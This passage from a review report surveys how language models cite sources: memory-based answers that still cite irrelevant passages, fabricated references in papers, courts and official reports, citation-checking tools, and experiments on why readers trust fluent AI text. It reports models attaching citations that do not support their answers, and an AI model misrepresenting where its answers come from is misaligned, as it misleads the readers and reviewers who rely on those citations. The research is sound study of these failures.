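The rise is probably partly because larger models store more facts and can detect when a passage conflicts with them. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's answer repeated the false date but added that the source looked wrong, which almost never happened with the smaller Qwen models. Relying on stored facts gave the true answer in this experiment because the passages were false, but it gives an outdated answer when a fact has changed since training.

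The citations did not show which answers came from memory. In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage, although no passage contained the date they gave.

### Bibliography entries

Rao and Callison-Burch tested bibliographic records in BibTeX, a common format, and their results show a similar dependence on memory. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash started with only each paper's title and first author. The papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and included famous papers, papers with few citations, and papers from 2025 or 2026, most of them too recent for the models to have learned.

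| Field | Famous papers | Rarely cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Title | 91% | 74% | 72% |
| Year | 99% | 88% | 67% |
| DOI | 90% | 73% | 52% |
| Pages | 93% | 75% | 41% |
| All nine fields together | 93% | 82% | 65% |

The difference between the columns suggests that search doesn't fully make up for missing knowledge. The models searched for 97% of the papers, so they rarely failed because they hadn't searched. Rao and Callison-Burch think that models often find the right paper but then reconstruct its details from memory, though they couldn't observe this directly. Recent papers may also be harder to find online.

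Most errors were omissions. Models left out 10.1% of the fields and invented 1.8%. The score for authors is generous, because the researchers required only the first author's surname, which was in the prompt. When they required every surname, accuracy across all papers fell from 91% to 80%.

One proposed correction for errors in model-written citations is clibib, a program that fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases without using a language model. When GPT-5 and Claude called it themselves, the share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. Results were better when a program looked up the record first and the model then revised its entry to match. Across all three models tested, this two-stage version raised correct fields from 83.6% to 91.5% and fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, and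 the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of correct fields.

The two-stage result depends on someone having already identified the paper. The program searched using the web address or DOI from the test's own data, which a user who knows only the title and first author wouldn't have. In the first version, the models had to find that identifier themselves, so the comparison favours the second version.

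### Checks outside the model

The simplest external check is to follow each link or look up each DOI. Rao and colleagues built a link checker, urlhealth, and let three models use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question with the checker and 46 in the main test, so it may have dropped many links instead of repairing them. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected.

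A link checker doesn't show whether a working page supports the claim that cites it. Paywalls, blocks on automated visitors and other problems prevented a clear result for 10–20% of links. Comparing each field of a citation with a database, as clibib does, also catches wrong authors and dates, but it fails when the database lacks the cited work. The same method can screen the references in submitted papers.

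Neither check can find citations that don't support the claims they are attached to. Models can compare a claim with the cited text, but they make mistakes. Amani and colleagues' model judges agreed with people on 93% of a sample, and Hirsch and colleagues' more detailed classification matched human labels on 76%.

Abbas and colleagues found a more serious failure when they tested a model trained to recognise whether one text implies another. It did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. They argue that any check of support must fail here, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument holds when memory and source agree, but in their experiment the passages gave a different date from the answer, which a good checker should have noticed. The result is better evidence that these checkers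 miss a changed date in otherwise similar text.

Even a perfect comparison of a claim with its source would miss some errors. The old PayPal article, for example, probably did support the claim that Chriss ran the company. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which discusses health information, therefore adds the question of whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose. For a medical claim, that depends on the study's age, design and patients.

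## Fabricated citations in papers, courts and official reports

Authors can delete an invented reference before anyone else sees it, so tests of models don't show how many end up in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues made the largest attempt to count them in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a random tenth of recent journal articles in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive.

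### How the count works

Zhao and colleagues checked only whether a work with the cited title exists.

1. A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of them.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed entries that did not look like academic works. That left 2.33% of references unmatched.
3. The program extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
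4. It looked up the rest in Google Scholar. It accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a matching record or showed that several papers cited a work with that title.

Some real works fail all four steps because the catalogues don't list them or the program misreads their titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall share of invented references instead of labelling individual ones. The unmatched share was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they attributed only the later increase to language models. For example, if 0.5% of references were unmatched before and 0.8% afterwards, they would estimate that language models invented 0.3% of references.

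| Collection | Papers examined | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for all of 2025, but their data end in August, so the last four months are a projection. The PubMed Central figure of 8,140 a month, almost two thirds of the monthly total, must also be an estimate for the whole archive, because the sample averages fewer than 300,000 references a month and 0.27% of that is under 800. SSRN has by far the highest rate, but its monthly count implies that the rate is based on only about 40,000 references, compared with about 860,000 for arXiv.

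Zhao and colleagues call their total a lower bound, and their method does miss some bad citations. A corrupted citation passes if its title is right. An invented work also passes once several papers have cited it, because Google Scholar then shows those citations, and the team found a growing number of such entries. But the method could also count real works as fabricated, because catalogues may not yet list the newest ones, and papers from 2025 cite newer works than papers from 2021 do. The Google Scholar search should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

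The evidence linking invented references to AI is correlational. Among arXiv's subfields, those whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers showed the same pattern. Invented references began rising most steeply in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of assistants that search the web and write citations automatically. Retrieval greatly reduces the share of citations a model invents, so this would be surprising, but it could happen if researchers began taking many more references from models. Researchers may also have been slow to start asking models for references. Zhao and colleagues did not test either explanation.

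### Who cites works that do not exist

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1. SSRN had more of the extreme cases, and the two shares there rose by 7.4 and 2.0 points. This suggests that many authors add a few of a model's suggestions to a mostly real list, and that papers written entirely by machine account for a small part of the problem.

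Researchers who cite invented works tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues compared them with others publishing in the same field at the same time, counting what each paper's last-named author had published up to 2022. Those who cited invented works had published 62% less on arXiv, 63% less on bioRxiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. By 2025 they were publishing at about the same rate as the others. Papers by single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references. Newcomers know less of the literature and so are less likely to notice a work that doesn't exist, and a small team has fewer people who might catch it.

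Invented references often name real researchers, usually prominent ones. The authors they list were 22% less likely to match an existing researcher than authors listed in real references. Those who did match had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors cited in real references from the same field and month. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common, a reported relative increase of 7.6%, which implies a rise from about 84% to 91%. Zhao and colleagues call this gender difference suggestive.

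The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. This skew may affect scientific credit more than the one in the fabricated references, because real references are far more numerous and point to works that exist. But it is weaker evidence about models, since inexperienced authors may cite famous names without a model's help.

### What moderators and journals catch

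arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that, by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in them were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were probably reacting to other faults in the same manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv appeared on the site.

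Peer review removed few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published version. This figure excludes any preprints that reviewers rejected. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had markedly fewer invented references and the least influential tenth had more, with no clear trend in between.

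### Why other counts differ

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers citing a work that did not exist rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

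The two teams agree that the problem grew quickly but disagree greatly about its size. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in just over three years of PubMed Central's open-access articles. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central had twice that many in August 2025 alone.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the methods, which helps to explain the gap. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, which were 97.1 million of the 125.6 million in their papers. They looked up each identifier and compared the record with the reference. If the two disagreed, they searched for the cited title elsewhere, used AI to set aside differences in formatting, and checked results by hand. This method catches an invented title with a real work's identifier but misses an invented reference that has no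 identifier. Invented works probably lack identifiers more often than real works do, because publishers often add them by looking the work up. Topaz's figure is therefore best read as a minimum, while Zhao's may include some real works that were hard to trace. The true number for biomedicine probably lies between them.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, relied more on checking by hand. They screened all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three leading conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). A program picked out references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv and whose titles had no close match. People then checked the 2,950 papers containing such references and found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%.

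That is about one paper in 39 for 2025, a much higher rate than Topaz's one in 458, but the fields and definitions differ. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference as invented if a similar paper existed but at least two details, such as the authors and venue, were wrong, so their total includes some corrupted citations. It leaves out invented books and articles from other journals, because the program did not look for them. Their total also doesn't show how many references were invented, since the checkers stopped at the first one in each paper.

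Smaller studies also found a rise. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked the references in papers from four high-performance computing conferences. They found no untraceable titles in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers, where 13 of 353 papers contained at least one. Some of the 38 were reworded titles of real works.

*Testing Our Foundations*, a paper by Denny, Barbre and colleagues for a 2027 conference on computing education, reports 3 invented references in the conference's 2025 papers and 17 in its 2026 papers. It also shows that ordinary errors can easily look like invented references. Of 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the cited work, 229 were correct in the printed paper but garbled in the publisher's database. Because ordinary errors can be mistaken for inventions, Zhao and colleagues needed a rate from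 before ChatGPT for comparison.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers in America and Britain support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, so an invented decision can mislead a judge about what the law is. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what appeared to be copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

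Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, since 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin had logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. These 1,390 cases outnumber those from all earlier years combined, but the quarterly number has been falling.

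Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because he is still finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of them were decided before the fourth quarter. Courts also rule weeks or months after lawyers file, so a decision from late 2026 may concern a brief written with an older model.

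British prosecutors have also cited cases that do not exist. On 29 October 2026 the High Court in London ruled on a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to keep prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. A senior prosecutor's written record of the decision referred three times to *R v J*, a supposed 2024 ruling that does not exist. She later said that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the principles she had drawn from *R v J* either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because the principles themselves were not wrong in law. In July the CPS had admitted citing AI-generated cases in an extradition appeal, where the errors were discovered before the hearing.

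Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributed 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, though the list includes suspected and disputed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed use of AI or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one case, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on an invented ruling that bore a senior judge's name.

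### How a false citation is traced to AI

In *Mata* the lawyers admitted using ChatGPT. In other cases the evidence of AI use is weaker. The High Court did not explain how *R v J* got into the prosecutor's record. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) traces the claim that AI was responsible to the *Guardian*, which understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

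Charlotin generally includes cases in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the entries in October 2026. Of the 587 American entries that involved lawyers, 321 listed the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", so in about four fifths of them nobody had established which tool the lawyer used.

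Courts usually infer that AI was involved because the cited case does not exist, but people also make mistakes with citations. *A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026) examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations.

 

About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT. Like Zhao and colleagues, they compare against an earlier baseline, but theirs is much higher. An increase of 0.3 percentage points, similar to the one in PubMed Central, would be easy to miss if the 6% varied slightly from year to year. The result therefore doesn't show that invented cases are rare, but it suggests that they are still a small part of all faulty legal citations. Charlotin, too, told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases.

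### Official and consultancy reports

Nobody has counted invented references in official reports as Zhao and colleagues did for papers, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited several studies that did not exist. Some of the report's links contained a marker that ChatGPT adds to citations. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

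Later that year Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report on its welfare compliance system. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. In June 2026, Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* described similar problems at another large consultancy.

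### What institutions now require

Many publishers and conferences ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but they rely on authors to answer honestly. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required disclosure, and none of the papers acknowledged using AI to generate citations. One paper included a link containing ChatGPT's name, although its authors had reported using AI only for grammar.

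Some institutions have begun to penalise fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* report that researchers who use hallucinated references will face a ban from arXiv. After final checks found such references in more than 100 accepted papers, the organisers of ACL 2026 issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review.

Sakai and colleagues advise against automatic penalties, because an author may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They would prefer conferences to agree on preventive measures first, such as tools that authors can run before submitting. Corrections after publication are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged had not been corrected.

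Courts mostly apply lawyers' existing duty to check what they file. One American state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. Penalties depend partly on what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, adding that a prompt admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty.

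England's High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who misuse AI could face anything from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings or referral to the police (Закон і Бізнес, *Прецедент, якого не існує*, 2026). After *R v J*, the Crown Prosecution Service reminded its staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources.

Sobel and his co-authors report that judges disagree about whether to treat errors produced by AI differently from other errors. They argue that courts should not, since a hallucinated citation has no distinctive form. Treating the errors alike would also spare courts from establishing which tool a lawyer used, though a court may still need to know how an error arose to decide whether the lawyer was careless or dishonest.

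### What checking tools can and cannot do

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, faulty DOIs and untraceable works.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
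| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The false alarms would be a greater burden in ordinary use, because invented references are much rarer there than in this test. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, 10,000 references would include 39 invented ones. If RefChecker performed as it did here, it would catch about 38 of them but also flag about 5,000 good references, so fewer than one in 100 flagged references would be invented. Three documents are too few for a reliable false-alarm rate, and much of the error came from misread PDFs and gaps in databases, which developers could reduce.

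Editors could save time by checking only papers with several flagged references, but they could miss many papers with invented ones. In the conference papers that Sakai and colleagues examined, 59 of the 77 papers with at least four flagged references contained an invented one, compared with 123 of the 2,256 papers with a single flag. An editor who checked only those 77 papers would have missed 236 of the 295 papers with invented references.

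Lawyers can look up a case in Citation Lookup, a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project, whose database holds more than 18 million citations. Nadia Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool confirms that a case exists, but not that it supports the argument or is still good law.

AI agents can also do some of this checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. It caught every non-existent case, 83% of the misquotations and 84% of the passages that misrepresented a case. When it could not search repeatedly, its overall detection rate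 was almost 20 percentage points lower. These figures don't measure how often the model objected to correct citations, which a court would also need to know.

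## Why readers believe fluent text

Many of the authors, reviewers and lawyers who failed to catch citations to invented works could have looked them up. One reason they didn't may be that, as "Stochastic Parrots" argued, readers imagine a speaker behind any text and read into well-formed prose beliefs and intentions that nobody has. The result is spurious fluency, coherent prose that readers take as a sign of meaning or reliability that the text lacks.

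If this explanation is right, readers' trust should depend on how a text is written, even when its accuracy stays the same, and on hints about the supposed speaker's state of mind, such as "I'm not sure". But people also show automation bias: they accept wrong advice from machines that write no prose, and disregard evidence against it. To show that fluency increases trust beyond this bias, an experiment has to compare fluent and non-fluent versions of the same advice.

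### Fluent mistranslations

Machine translation is useful for separating fluency from accuracy because a translation can be fluent but wrong, or clumsy but roughly right. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), a pilot study that Bender and her co-authors cite, analysed responses from 89 people in the United States. Each read five machine-translated news passages and rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation of each passage. For the fourth passage, 29 people saw a good machine translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw one that was fluent but misleading.

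The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, although the next good translation restored it. The fluent but misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, and chance could explain the difference between that group and the group that saw a good translation. Fluency may therefore have kept a serious error from lowering trust, though it did not raise trust in this study.

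The clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of the readers who had understood every other passage misunderstood it, so they had good reason to trust it less. Martindale and Carpuat also did not check whether people in the misleading group understood the human translation well enough to notice the contradiction. With one passage of each kind and 28 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

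In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a man over a mistranslated "good morning" post because they thought he was planning an attack, according to Magid (2017) in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to the *Haaretz* story quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. If the translation had been garbled, someone might have asked an Arabic-speaking officer to check the post. But the post is too short to show much about the effect of fluent prose, and Bender and colleagues use it mainly to suggest that longer passages could hide errors better.

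### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 people with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions, because the researchers chose many on which the models were unsure.

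When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models contained useful information about their own reliability that the explanations did not convey. The results were similar for all three models, but the models differed in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models are harder to judge.

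Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation for 179 of the participants. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest. This is the best evidence here that prose itself persuades readers. It also fits the idea of an imagined speaker, since a person who can explain an answer at length usually knows something about it.

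Most participants knew little about the subjects, so believing the model was often sensible. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports another experiment in which participants also struggled to tell when to follow an AI. On 122 low-confidence questions, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

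### When an answer expresses doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers expressed doubt, whether or not they were right. Everyone could use other sources.

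| What participants saw | People | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" in half of them | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" in half of them | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The people without AI did best, probably because they looked things up. They reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. When the AI was wrong, people who saw those answers were correct 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. When the AI was right, they were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9%. If those effects stayed the same, access to the AI would improve people's overall accuracy once it was right more than about 75% of the time.

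The first-person wording significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy, while the smaller effects of the impersonal wording could be due to chance. People who read "I'm not sure" more often attributed the uncertainty to the system's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who read the impersonal version more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). We would expect this difference if readers treat the words as a report from a speaker. However, the two wordings did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy, and the first-person version did not make the system seem more human.

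In the first-person group, adding doubt to wrong answers raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, but adding it to right answers lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. On these figures, adding doubt at random would help only if more than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. An assistant that is usually right therefore has to express doubt selectively. It can do this only as well as its internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

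Steyvers and colleagues simulated selective doubt by choosing, from ratings already collected, those in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these ratings, people's judgements were closer to the model's actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a simulation, nobody used an assistant whose wording was consistently reliable.

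Developers may also have reasons not to make models express doubt. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt reduced people's stated willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the people who rate answers for post-training are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Training on such ratings could remove the phrases that make readers more careful. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident responses were wrong.

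### Wrong advice without prose

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly people can follow a machine that offers no explanation. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

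| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are at least as large as those in the experiments with prose, so people's acceptance of a chatbot's mistakes does not by itself show that they imagined a speaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the clinical studies it identified tested this directly. The length experiment comes closer to a direct test, because some people saw little more than an answer and others saw a paragraph defending it. Its results support the idea that prose further increases confidence, but they don't separate the effect of imagining a speaker from the effect of seeing what looks like evidence.

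### Citations that few people open

Citations are meant to let readers check an answer, but they can also reassure readers who don't check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search on the answer, while others saw links from earlier participants' unrelated questions.

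In one study, people trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small. The reported statistics imply that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The effect may also be less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated ten ratings from the same person as independent. People also trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

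Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. But trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Random citations therefore seem to raise trust mainly when people don't check them.

People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where checking meant just moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Those who checked gave lower ratings, either because checking revealed a problem or because doubtful people were more likely to check.

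*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found similar habits among users of several chatbots. ChatGPT's users engaged with references most, but their rates were only about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction remained high even for systems with less accurate references. People may also overstate how much they check. In the medical experiment, participants reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that a link's title was enough if it agreed with the answer.

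Researchers are not much more careful than other readers, by their own account. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models for *GhostCite* and also surveyed authors and reviewers. Of 94 authors, 41.5% said they copied bibliography entries without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI, 17.3% said they cited papers it suggested without reading them. Among 30 reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The samples are small, but the answers help explain why so many invented references survive peer review.

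In experiments reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), providing sources made people less likely to rely on a model's wrong answers and more likely to rely on its right ones. According to the paper, broken or worthless links would presumably not have this benefit.

### When errors become rarer

People find rare things harder to spot, and they may stop looking if a system is nearly always right. Readers could therefore catch a smaller share of a more accurate model's errors. The table shows three invented cases.

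| Claims that are wrong | Share of errors readers catch | Wrong claims that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 6% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 4% | 10% | 3.6% |

When the error rate was 10%, errors that readers missed made up 5% of claims. Cutting the rate to 6% leaves readers slightly worse off, because they catch so few of the remaining errors. At 4% they are better off, even though they catch only a tenth of the errors. Once the error rate is below 5%, readers can't end up with more false claims per answer than before, even if they stop checking altogether.

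None of the experiments described here measured this trade-off for text written by a language model. The closest is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), in which people searched images for a letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the shape it identified as the T, and the researchers varied its accuracy from 50% to 95%. People did better overall with more accurate advice but noticed fewer of the AI's errors when it was very accurate. They found it much harder to notice that the AI had missed a T than that it had marked the wrong shape, which suggests that readers may also struggle to notice what a fluent summary leaves out.

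In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that better AI advice can make people's final decisions worse. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 CVs each and told them how good their AI assistance was. Those with better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with worse AI. Experienced recruiters, who had the most to add, accounted for the effect.

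His mathematical model shows how this can happen without anyone being foolish. Suppose a recruiter considers the effort of checking a CV as bad as a 10% chance of being wrong, and checking always reveals the truth. If the AI leaves a 20% chance of error on each candidate, the recruiter checks every CV and makes no mistakes. If a better AI leaves an 8% chance, checking is no longer worth the effort, so the recruiter gets 8% of the decisions wrong. A perfect AI would leave no errors.

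For text, the outcome probably depends on the reader. Someone who knows little about a subject catches few errors anyway, so they lose little by checking less, while an expert who stops checking loses much more. People may also use a better system more often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then offered an average of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively, for a chance to use the tool to win $0.50. If people asked the 4% model in the table twice as many questions as the 10% model, they would accept more false claims in total, along with many more true ones.

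### Attempts to make readers more careful

Intervening early may help, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Warnings can help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that non-experts doing simulated medical tasks were less likely to adopt an AI's biases when told it could make mistakes. But in experiments by Matzen and colleagues, people missed errors even though the instructions told them the AI could be wrong. Asking them to take particular care with images that contained no T helped them find Ts the AI had missed.

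Better presentation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. They missed small errors with large effects when they used the existing detailed log of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

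## Whether training on text leaves models without meaning

Readers may imagine a speaker behind a text that has none. Whether the text also lacks meaning is a separate question, and "Stochastic Parrots" took its answer from an earlier paper. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.)

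### The argument and the octopus

The argument has three premises.

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for anyone to learn the relation.

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to convey by using it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Dictionary knowledge helps but is rarely enough. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to think of a hand tucked inside a coat. The second premise is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict text.

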